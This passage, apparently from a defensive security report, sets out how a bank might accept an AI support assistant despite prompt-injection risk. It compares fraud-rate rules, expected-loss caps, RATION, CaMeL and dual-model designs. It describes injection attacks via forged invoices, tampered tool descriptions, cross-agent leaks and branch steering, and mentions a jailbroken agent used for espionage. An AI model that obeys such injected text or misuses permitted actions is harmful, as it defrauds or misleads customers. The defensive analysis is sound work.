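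Few attackers could do this to the bank, though a criminal who had broken into the company that converts customers' documents into text for the assistant might be one. An ordinary fraudster could more easily invent a new attack after the launch. The stronger Shade's results against Claude Opus 5 show how quickly a new attacker can make an old rate useless. Singh concludes that only continued monitoring, with the power to revoke approval, or tighter limits on access can contain this risk.

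### The case for skilled testers

Advocates of red-teaming could reply that most of these objections apply to counting attacks, while the best testers are there to find them. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", where one working attack is valuable whatever the success rate. If a tester gets the assistant to change a stranger's phone number, the bank can require a check on such changes without knowing how many other invoices would have worked.

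Skilled people also find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that human attackers are often the most effective because they bring creativity and knowledge of the target system. Their online competition set 40 challenges and offered $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded, then use what they saw to rewrite their attacks.

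*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a determined search for failures can turn up ones too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. It instead proposes estimating the risk at full scale from a smaller sample of realistic queries, such as past messages from users. The bank could do this for accidental failures, but it has no messages from attackers who have not tried anything yet.

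Kaur's mathematics supports using skilled testers, since a campaign that separates risky systems from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Before relying on such a campaign, the bank must estimate q₁ and q₀. To estimate q₁, it could plant a known weakness in several copies of the assistant and see how often testers who haven't been told about it find a way in. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires copies that the bank already has good reason to consider acceptable. If the testers find nearly all the planted weaknesses and rarely break the acceptable copies, their failure to break the real assistant is strong evidence that its risk is acceptable. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build deliberately dangerous models for comparison but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

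## Can a maximum failure rate serve as the acceptance criterion?

Organisations already use some customer-facing controls that they know will fail a certain share of the time. For two of these, face login and fraud scoring for online payments, published rules set the highest failure rate allowed. A bank might hope to approve its support assistant in the same way.

### Limits on face login

A face matcher used for login can reject the real customer (a false non-match) or accept someone else (a false match). Raising the score needed for a match makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US agencies' online services, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

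The 1 in 10,000 limit applies to strangers who present their own faces and make no effort to look like the customer. NIST sets a separate limit for attackers who hold up a photograph or wear a mask. The system must try to detect these spoofs, and NIST recommends, but does not require, that tests show it accepts fewer than 7% of them. That limit is 700 times looser than the one for accidental matches.

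A 7% success rate would be alarming on its own. If each try were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get in about half the time. Other rules make the figure tolerable:

- A face can only unlock an account together with a physical device, such as the customer's phone, so the attacker has to steal that as well.
- After ten failures in a row, the system must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 100, it must switch face login off. The limits are five and 50 for systems without adequate spoof detection.
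- Customers must always have another way to log in, so switching off the face matcher does not shut them out.

NIST is cautious because a false match rate does not account for active impersonation, and because anyone can photograph a face, so it is not a secret.

The limits also change. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened the false match limit from 1 in 1,000, partly because the technology had improved. In its comments to NIST, the face-recognition company FaceTec quoted a spoof limit of 15% from an earlier draft and asked for a limit of zero. No finite test could show that a product meets a limit of zero, and NIST settled on 7%.

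### Payments that skip a security check

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer must give at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and an approval on their phone. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip this step for payments it judges low-risk. The provider must combine factors such as the customer's past spending and location into a risk score for each payment. It can't use the exemption if it detects warning signs such as malware or a known type of fraud.

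The exemption also depends on the provider's record. Its fraud rate must not exceed a reference rate, which is stricter for larger payments. The version of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these rates:

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
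| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

The provider calculates its rate over 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of that type

Fraud counts toward a provider's fraud rate even if the provider recovers the money or the payment went through strong authentication. A provider that handles €1 billion of online card payments in a quarter can skip strong authentication on payments of up to €500 only if fraud is no more than €100,000. With €600,000 of fraud, the ceiling drops to €250. If fraud stays above €1.3 million, the provider loses the exemption for all card payments. The European Banking Authority (EBA) says providers calculate one rate for each type of payment, not one for each price band. A provider can therefore lose its exemption for large card payments because of fraud on small ones.

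Auditors check how a provider calculates its rates, and the provider must tell its regulator immediately when a rate exceeds the limit. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption in that price band until the rate has been within the limit for a quarter.

A replacement for these rules is close. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none, and that the European Parliament had yet to vote. According to Zammit and Savona, lawyers at WH Partners, the compromise text keeps the exemption and calls for the EBA to update the technical standards, so the reference rates may change.

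### Why these limits work, and what the assistant lacks

A failed face login is easy to recognise, so the system can count failures and lock the attacker out. The assistant often can't detect a failed attack. If it ignores hidden instructions in an invoice and answers the customer's question, the conversation looks like any other. The bank could instead limit completed actions, for example to one change of phone number per customer each month.

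Payment fraud is also easy to count, because customers notice missing money and complain, and every loss has a value in euros. Refunds issued by the assistant would leave a similar record. A leaked address or balance might not, since the customer may never find out where a scam caller got the information. The assistant could therefore appear to meet a limit on leaks because nobody reported any.

Both precedents have a fallback. Customers who can no longer log in with their face can use another method, and a provider that loses its exemption can go back to strong authentication. The assistant's fallback is the bank's support staff. A bank that has cut its support staff because the assistant answers most questions may be unable to switch the assistant off, even if its acceptance criterion requires it.

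Another advantage of the payment rule over a laboratory test is that it measures what criminals actually steal. If they invent a method that nobody thought to test for, the fraud rate still rises. But a new system has no record, so the bank would have to start with a small group of customers or very low limits, and expand only after some months of results.

### A cap on the attack success rate

The simplest criterion for the assistant would be a cap on its attack success rate, such as 0.1%. This resembles NIST's spoof limit, because both rates are measured in tests with simulated attackers. NIST can refer testers to an international standard for spoof attacks, but prompt injection tests differ so much that a 0.1% cap would also have to specify the test conditions.

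A cap works better for accidental errors. The bank could require the assistant to change the wrong detail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 genuine requests, and check this against its own customers' conversations. This would be equivalent to the false match limit, since those customers aren't trying to defeat the system.

A single cap on successful attacks has the further drawback of counting them all equally, so a wrongly refunded £5 fee counts as much as a stolen account. Expected loss corrects for this by weighting each success by its cost.

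### From success rate to money lost

Suppose attackers try 10,000 times a month to get a refund they aren't owed, and 0.1% of attempts, or ten, succeed. If the bank has set no limit on refunds and each success costs £2,000, it loses £20,000 a month. If ordinary code refuses any refund above £50, the bank loses at most £500 a month. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. All the figures are invented.

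| Attack success rate | Successes a month | Monthly loss at £2,000 each | Monthly loss with a £50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | £2,000 | £50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | £20,000 | £500 |
| 1% | 100 | £200,000 | £5,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | £10 million | £250,000 |

The cap cuts the loss by a factor of 40. To reduce the loss to £500 a month without it, the bank would need a model that failed against only 1 attack in 40,000. Supporting that claim would take about 120,000 independent trials with no successful attack. Testers can check a £50 cap with a handful of requests.

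An expected-loss criterion might therefore be "no more than £1,000 a month from wrongful refunds". This is easier to compare with the bank's risk tolerance than a success rate, and the project team can meet it by limiting the damage as well as by choosing a better model. But the refund cap doesn't limit losses from the assistant's other abilities. A changed phone number could cost a customer their savings, and the harm from a leaked address that lets a violent ex-partner find someone has no obvious monetary value. The bank needs to count its customers' losses as well as its own.

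Expected loss depends on how much authority the assistant has, and companies may be tempted to give a better model more of it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models this choice. A firm's expected security loss is:

α / (α + d) × λαθ

Here α is how widely the firm deploys AI, d is its spending on security, θ is the AI's capability, and λ is the severity of a breach. The fraction is the chance of a breach, and the rest is the damage. Capability increases the damage because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems wider access.

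If the firm always spends the best amount on security, a more capable AI model can be a reason to deploy less. Suppose λ is 4 and the firm's readiness to use AI, which adds to the benefits, is 5 (all figures are in arbitrary units). The most profitable level of deployment is 3 when capability is 1, falls to 2 when capability reaches 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9.

This result holds only if firms give more capable models more access. If the bank moved to a stronger model but kept the same four abilities and the same limits, the damage term would stop growing and the effect would disappear. Choi assumes that some firms do link access to capability and does not measure how common this is, but cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

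### When attackers repeat what works

The £20,000 estimate depends on next month being similar to last month. That is a reasonable assumption for accidental errors, but an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again and may sell it to others. The bank could go from the second row of the table to the last within days.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a working attack spreads and half of all attempts succeed. The true expected loss without a refund cap is then:

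0.99 × £20,000 + 0.01 × £10 million ≈ £120,000

A bank that estimated its losses from quiet months would underestimate them by a factor of six. It would probably not notice in time, because there is an 89% chance that a year passes without a bad month. With the £50 cap, the expected loss is about £3,000, still six times the quiet-month figure, but the worst month costs £250,000 instead of £10 million.

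Meta's Instagram breach followed this pattern, since the support assistant's record before April 2026 would have given no warning of the attacks.

The EU's payment rule has the same weakness, since a provider may exceed the limit for two full quarters before it loses the exemption. This delay may be tolerable where many criminals use different methods, because losses then change gradually. Losses from the assistant could rise much faster, because one wording may work against every customer. The bank would need a limit that takes effect within minutes, such as blocking further refunds by the assistant once the day's total reaches £5,000. The bank could then lose at most £5,000 a day, even if every attack succeeded.

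### Counting risk during a task

In *RATION* (October 2026), Du, Chaudhari and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers build running totals of this kind into an agent's permissions. They do so because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. For example, instructions hidden in a log could lead an agent to repeatedly restart a service, which it is permitted to do, until nobody can use it.

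RATION works in two stages. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and lists any limits it contains, such as who may receive an email, or a maximum of $200 per transfer or three emails in total. The model also sorts the request into a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of allowed tools, as well as thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. The thresholds are normally set at the 95th percentile of past tasks, so about one in 20 ordinary tasks would exceed any given threshold.

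Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not on the list. When a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against indirect injection on four sets of simulated tasks.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
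|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

RATION blocked little legitimate work. The differences in ordinary tasks completed are all within the margins of error, which reach 12 points for AgentDyn. A defence that limits the agent's tools cut attack success on DTap further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 29.0% of its ordinary tasks.

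The high attack success rates without a defence partly reflect the choice of models. Du and colleagues ran the main tests on GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 because attacks still worked on them often enough to measure a difference. On DTap, the hardest benchmark, about one attack in six succeeded despite the defence, which would be far too many for a bank to rely on it alone.

Most of the protection came from plain rules. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits alone reduced attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the list of allowed tools brought it to 5.9%. The thresholds based on past behaviour cut it to 1.4%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack (57.3%, down from 63.6%). In DTap's telecoms tasks, the thresholds made no difference to attack success.

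The researchers also adapted attacks to RATION, using the telecoms tasks. The best attack succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's own attacks. Most of the successful attacks tampered with the descriptions that tell the agent what each tool does. Adding a check that restored the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%.

The bank could use explicit limits to stop the fake invoice. A customer who asks whether an invoice is genuine has not asked to change a phone number, so the code could block that call whatever the invoice contains. But RATION derives its limits from the user's request, which it assumes is trustworthy. A fraudster who logs in with a stolen password and asks for a new phone number could therefore get limits that allow the change. The thresholds also rise each time the agent exceeds them, so a bank that wants to promise its risk owner a maximum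 loss needs totals that stay fixed.

### Giving every action a risk score

A different approach is to score each action and refuse those above a threshold. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, a study from November, let an agent propose actions but leave the decision to software outside it. An action goes ahead only if the requester's credentials are valid, the action obeys four fixed rules, the machine that will run it passes an integrity check, and its risk score is no higher than a threshold. The score runs from 0 to 100:

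risk = 0.35 × prompt + 0.25 × user + 0.20 × compliance + 20 × (1 − trust)

The prompt score reflects how suspicious the text looks, the user score reflects how unusual the person's behaviour is, and the compliance score reflects how sensitive the data is. Each runs from 0 to 100. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the request passes through less reliable intermediaries.

Suppose a fake invoice scores 90 for its text, but the customer who uploaded it is behaving normally (20), the data is fairly sensitive (60) and trust is 0.9. Text can contribute at most 35 points to the total, which here is 50.5. Ali and colleagues mainly used a threshold of 75, so the action would go ahead unless another check stopped it.

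The test used 2,000 artificial requests, made up of 1,093 attacks, 555 legitimate requests that the system should have allowed, and 352 harmless requests that broke the access rules. The table shows how the threshold affected the results when the system used the fixed rules and the risk score.

| Highest risk score allowed | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
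| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more attacks and refused 77 more legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that an organisation should choose the lower threshold if one successful attack harms it more than about 0.84 refused requests. This figure applies only to their mixture of requests, in which attacks outnumbered legitimate requests by two to one. If the bank's assistant handled a million legitimate requests and 10,000 attacks a month, the same change would block about 840 more attacks and refuse about 139,000 more legitimate requests, or about 165 for each extra attack blocked. That might be worthwhile for a change of phone number, but hardly for a £5 refund, so the bank would need a separate threshold for each of the assistant's abilities.

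The risk score itself blocked few additional attacks. Conventional access rules, with a check that users reach only their own organisation's data, blocked 72.3% of the attacks without refusing any legitimate request. Adding the outside policy and the risk score raised this only to 74.6%. In the full system, 46.6% of prompt injections still succeeded, because they asked for actions that the user was allowed to take. The choice of weights can also make the threshold ineffective. When the researchers gave trust more weight, no attack scored above 73.6, so a limit of 75 blocked none of them.

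These percentages do not predict what would happen in a real bank, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, assigned the scores artificially, and used no language model.

Two specific rules worked much better in tests on AgentDojo. The first allowed money and messages to go only to destinations that the user had named or that were already in the organisation's directory. The second required a matching word in the user's request for high-risk actions such as changing a password. In the banking tasks, these rules blocked 143 of 144 attacks and interfered with one of 16 legitimate tasks, where the user had asked to edit a scheduled payment in words that the second rule didn't recognise. The test replayed recorded tool calls, so it shows what the rules would stop if an agent obeyed every injection.

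The rules worked less well when the harm was in a message's content. In the workplace-chat tasks, they blocked 75% of attacks but missed phishing links sent to real colleagues. The bank's assistant could cause similar harm by telling a customer to ring a fraudster's number.

The EU payment rule also requires a risk score for every transaction, but each provider sets its own passing score, and the fraud rate shows whether it chose well. The bank could likewise use risk scores to decide which requests need an extra check, while basing its acceptance criterion on the losses that follow.

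### Limits on the attacker's effort

A risk owner might instead accept the assistant if attacking it takes more effort than an attacker is likely to spend. One way to estimate that effort is to break an attack into steps and score the difficulty of each. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) does this by combining CVSS with attack-defence trees. Each tree has the attacker's goal at the top, branches for the ways to reach it, and defences attached to individual steps.

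Nagaraja and Bahsi's example is a healthcare assistant, and one of the attacker's goals is to leak patient records. They score each step for exploitability, which is higher for easier steps. The formula comes from CVSS version 3.1:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

If an attacker can choose between several steps, the method takes the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest step. If the attacker must complete every step, it takes the lowest score. The method adds impact only once, at the goal.

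In one of their illustrations, an attacker must gain access and then carry out an injection, and a higher score means an easier step. There are two ways to gain access, which score 2.8 and 1.6, so that step takes the easier way's score of 2.8. The injection scores 2.1, and so does the whole path, because the injection is the harder step. Adding 3.6 for impact gives 5.7 out of 10.

This method helps a bank see where one defence would interrupt several attacks. In the healthcare example, Nagaraja and Bahsi found that many threats passed through a few shared points. They also rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4, so a team can compare its benefit with its cost.

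It works less well as an acceptance limit. The score for the injection depends on whether most of the ways to gain access are simple or complex, and a tie counts as complex. If there are two simple ways in and the bank makes one of them complex, the exploitability of a typical injection step falls from 2.8 to 1.6, although the attacker can still use the other. This treatment of ties, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, makes the system look safer, so a team could meet a limit by securing only half of the ways in.

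The score also leaves out the price of an attack, which may matter more to a criminal than its complexity. An attacker who expects to make money will continue as long as:

cost per attempt < success rate × gain per success

With a 0.1% success rate and a gain of £2,000, any attempt that costs less than £2 is worthwhile for the fraudster. With the £50 refund cap, an attempt has to cost less than 5p. The bank could therefore make attempts more expensive, for instance by closing accounts that send suspicious documents so that the fraudster has to keep opening new ones.

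Estimates of the effort an attack takes can go out of date quickly, because AI can take over work that used to need skilled people. Choi cites a large cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a jailbroken Claude Code agent automated major stages of the attack.

That campaign was espionage, not fraud against a support assistant, so it is weak evidence of how much effort an attack on the bank would take. But an estimate based on people carrying out every stage of the campaign would have been too high.

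If the cost of attacking the bank's assistant fell from £1 per attempt to 1p, an attack that the £50 cap had made unprofitable would become profitable. More attackers would then try, and the bank's assumption of 10,000 attempts a month would be too low. A fixed daily limit on total refunds would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how many people attack or what it costs them.

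## Can a system be acceptable if its AI component can be deceived?

A £5,000 daily limit on refunds holds even if every attack on the model succeeds, so the bank can state its largest daily loss from refunds without knowing the attack success rate. The bank could judge the whole assistant the same way, by assuming that the model does whatever an attacker wants and working out the worst harm that could result. Under this assumed-compromise criterion, the bank approves the assistant only if it can tolerate that harm.

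The criterion turns David C's way of judging harm into a test for approval, and it makes approval depend entirely on the code around the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares that code to an operating system, which checks each program's requests because programs are untrusted. The code must check every action that matters and be impossible to bypass.

A provider can then replace the model without changing the worst case, because the bank has already assumed that the model will behave as badly as it can. The same limits apply when the model makes a mistake without being attacked. Tightening a rule also can't allow anything that the old rule forbade. Training doesn't guarantee this, as Anthropic found when early versions of a model became more likely to obey pasted text.

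The drawback of this criterion is that it treats a model that resists 99.9% of attacks the same as one that resists none, so the bank may give up useful features that would rarely have gone wrong.

### Limiting what the model can do after it reads something

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The stranger who wrote the fake invoice has no right to change a customer's phone number, so the assistant loses that ability once it reads the invoice.

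NCC Group, a security consultancy, warns that anything a model writes after reading untrusted text is itself untrusted. The restriction must therefore last as long as the invoice, or even a summary of it, remains in the conversation. The rule also depends on correctly identifying who wrote each piece of text. If a customer pastes a scam email into the chat, the bank's software will probably treat the text as the customer's own.

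Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler check. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The bank's assistant takes untrustworthy inputs, has access to private data and can make changes. Meta says an agent with all three properties must not act without human approval or another reliable check. The bank can't remove untrustworthy inputs, because anyone with a stolen password can type a message. Without private data, the assistant could answer only general questions. The most practical choice is to restrict what it can change. Meta does this with an imaginary travel assistant, which must ask a person to confirm every booking.

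Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) cautions that this kind of rule works only if developers label every input and tool correctly, and that attackers can find ways to manipulate inputs that were once trustworthy.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

If uploading a document switches off the assistant's tools, a customer can't upload a letter and get a refund in the same conversation. Developers can avoid this by using two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model takes the customer's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes information between them. The two can be copies of the same model with different permissions.

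The code must not pass the quarantined model's answer directly to the privileged model, since the answer could contain the attacker's instructions. NCC Group suggests passing only safe kinds of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, and checking them with ordinary code. A malicious document can then still make the quarantined model return a wrong number, but it can't send a new command to the privileged model.

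*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on this kind of isolation. Each limits the agent's flexibility somewhat so that untrusted text can't freely determine its actions.

| Design pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list, by controlling the user's message |
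| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a further step combines the answers | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model acts and a quarantined model reads | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
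| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once it has become a specific request | Influence that request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to combine patterns, and they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. For a customer service chatbot, they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Their example is a furniture shop's chatbot that reads only customers' messages and the shop's own information, so the main danger comes from the messages. The bank's assistant also reads documents written by strangers, so it needs a quarantined reader too.

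### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines the two-model design with labels on every piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how it works. A customer might, for example, upload a letter and type, "Change my phone number to the one in this letter."

1. The request becomes a program. The privileged model sees the customer's request but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

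```
letter = read_upload()
number = ask_reader("Find the phone number", letter)
change_phone(number)
```

2. Ordinary code runs the program. This code, called the interpreter, goes through the program line by line and makes the tool calls. At the second line it asks the quarantined model to find the number. Hidden instructions in the letter may mislead that model, but they can't add a line to the program.

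3. The data carry labels. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The phone number came from the letter, so it carries the letter's label, as would anything calculated from it.

4. The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. A policy is a short function that receives the name of the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call. The bank's policy might be that a new phone number must come from the customer's own message. This number came from an upload, so the interpreter refuses to change it.

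Without the final check, a fraudster who forged the letter would succeed and leave the program unchanged, since it is exactly what the customer asked for. Setting the program in advance protects the choice of actions, which researchers call control-flow integrity, but only the labels and policies protect the data those actions use.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) formalizes this reasoning. In its model of such systems, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. This guarantee is closer to the assurance a database gives than to any that training can provide.

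The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly, but Garby, Gordon and Sands found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes doesn't. For example, a program might set "urgent" to no and change it to yes only if a letter mentions a deadline. If the letter doesn't mention one, "urgent" can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the letter. They also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because each refusal reveals something about the data. Programmers can fix both problems, unlike the weakness in the model.

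Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a program that fails at its last step may already have made other changes. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, an extension that maps every path through the program before running it and checks rules that cover the whole sequence, such as "no change of address before a fresh login". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT passes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

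### Measurements of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, with 949 attacks against each of five models.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
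| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark, since stronger adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model in other tests. The case for using CaMeL with a current model therefore depends more on its design than on these percentages. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's security policies, so the test measured only the benefit of fixing the program in advance.

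The attacks that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL all used the same gap. When an agent looked something up, it included the result in its instructions to another agent, whose privileged model then read any attacker's text in the result as a request from its user. In a demonstration, instructions hidden in a database of job applicants led a notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider, although all three agents were running CaMeL. The extended version closes the gap by sending instructions and data separately. The bank would need something similar if its assistant passed complaints to another AI agent.

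Two simplified versions of CaMeL gave opposite results. *The Framing Gap* (2026) kept the split between planner and reader but not the full system of labels. No attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 32.5% against a model trained to resist injection. *INFUSE* (2026) kept a check on commands but left out the quarantined reader, and found no clear reduction in attacks. The tests used different tasks, so they don't show which part matters most, but they suggest that a bank shouldn't expect a policy check alone to protect it as well as CaMeL does.

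### Redesigning the bank's assistant

The bank can now go through the assistant's abilities and decide which to keep.

| Ability | Decision | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Reading uploaded documents | Stays, with a quarantined reader | The reader has no tools and returns only fixed fields, such as the type of document, its date and an amount |
| Looking up account data | Stays | The account number comes from the customer's login, never from the model, and replies contain no outside links or images |
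| Refunding fees of up to £50 | Stays | The fee must appear on the account, the money must go back to that account, and refunds stop once the day's total reaches £5,000 |
| Refunding larger fees | Needs approval by staff | Staff see the bank's own record of the fee, not just the assistant's summary |
| Changing a postal address | Needs a fresh login | The customer enters the address in the bank's own form and approves it there |
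| Changing a phone number or email address | Goes | The assistant can only open the settings page, where the bank's usual checks apply |

Phone numbers and email addresses get the strictest treatment because the bank may send security codes to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chatbot refers customers to the settings page to change a password.

A fresh login is necessary because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder has authorised. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that goes ahead. Similarly, EU rules already require the customer's authentication code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount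 and the payee.

The assistant should also have no standing access to customer records. If each session has its own short-lived credential for one account, someone who steals some credentials gets far less than the attackers who took Drift's tokens.

The redesign doesn't fully satisfy the Rule of Two because the privileged model still reads messages that a fraudster could have written, sees account data and issues small refunds. The bank relies on the rule's exception for "another reliable means of validation", which here is the code that checks each fee and the daily total.

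### The new worst case

The worst case depends on how far the attacker has got into the system. The table assumes that the models follow the attacker's instructions and that the code around them works.

| What the attacker controls | Worst case before | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice that a customer uploads | The attacker's phone number on the account, and possibly control of it | A wrong document type, date or amount |
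| Text that a customer pastes into the chat | The same | Refunds of real fees to that customer, and false advice |
| A customer's stolen password | The same | A view of the account, which the password already gives, and refunds to the victim |
| The models in every session | The accounts of everyone who uses the assistant | £5,000 of refunds a day, and false advice to everyone |

The loss could reach £150,000 in 30 days if refunds restart automatically each morning and nobody investigates, but only £5,000 if they stay off until a member of staff has looked into the cause. A fraudster would also have little reason to try to deceive the AI, since the money can go only to customers who paid the fees.

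False advice is now the most serious risk. A compromised model could tell customers that their accounts are under attack and give them a fraudster's number to call, and some might lose their savings. Limiting the assistant's tools can't prevent this. The bank's code could remove phone numbers and web addresses that aren't on an approved list, but a model could spell out a number in words. The bank could rule out this attack by letting the model choose only from prewritten answers, but the assistant would then lose much of what makes a language model useful.

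An attacker would find it difficult to reach many customers this way. An invoice affects only the session of the customer who uploads it, and its wording never reaches the model that talks to the customer. The attacker would have to persuade thousands of people to paste the same text, or tamper with something every session uses, such as the bank's help pages. But the assumed-compromise criterion, strictly applied, does not take that difficulty into account. The bank must therefore either justify accepting the risk of false advice with other evidence or restrict what the assistant can say.

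Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answers. NCC Group says that under its two-model design, a product review containing a prompt injection could at worst cause an incorrect summary. That would do little harm to someone choosing a toaster, but an incorrect summary of a scam letter could harm a bank customer far more.

The design can also produce wrong answers without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a similar machine or period when they couldn't find the data requested. The program had been written in advance, so it sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. The bank's assistant might answer a question about March's fees with April's.

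### Misuse of permitted actions

Suppose the privileged model writes a program that refunds a late fee if an uploaded letter shows that the customer was in hospital. An attacker who forges the letter gets the refund without adding any instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker makes the program take a branch it already contains.

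Researchers identified branch steering when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen. Such an agent can't know in advance what it will see, so its program needs many branches. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) then tested 74 branch steering and related attacks. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the adapted CaMeL, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). The adapted version had no policies on data, so the result shows that a fixed program alone gives little protection against these attacks.

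Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, gives each branch a list of the websites, tools and values it may use. It stopped every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. They designed the benchmark around COBRA's protections, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other researchers.

COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true, or limit how often an agent repeats a permitted action. Similarly, the bank's code can confirm that the customer paid the fee, but it can't confirm from the hospital letter that the customer was ill. The £50 and £5,000 limits therefore still matter.

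### When the rules are wrong

Code can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow harm if the policy is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that using another language model to write the policies would bring back the uncertainty the code was meant to remove. The bank's staff can instead write and review the policies for the assistant's six abilities by hand.

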